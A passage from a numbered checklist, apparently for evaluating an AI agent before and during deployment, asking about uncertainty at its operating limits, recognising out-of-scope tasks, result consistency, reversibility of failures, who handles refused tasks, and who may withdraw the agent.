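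4. How wide are the uncertainties at the operating limit, and would the decision change at the pessimistic end?
5. Can staff or software recognise a task outside the limit before the agent starts, and how often do they get it wrong?
6. How often does the agent change its result when it repeats a task or gets the same request in different words?
7. What is the worst thing a failure could do, and can someone notice and undo it in time?
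8. Who takes the tasks the agent refuses, and do they have enough time and skill to do them?
9. Which changes will trigger a new test, and who has the authority to withdraw the agent if it does worse?
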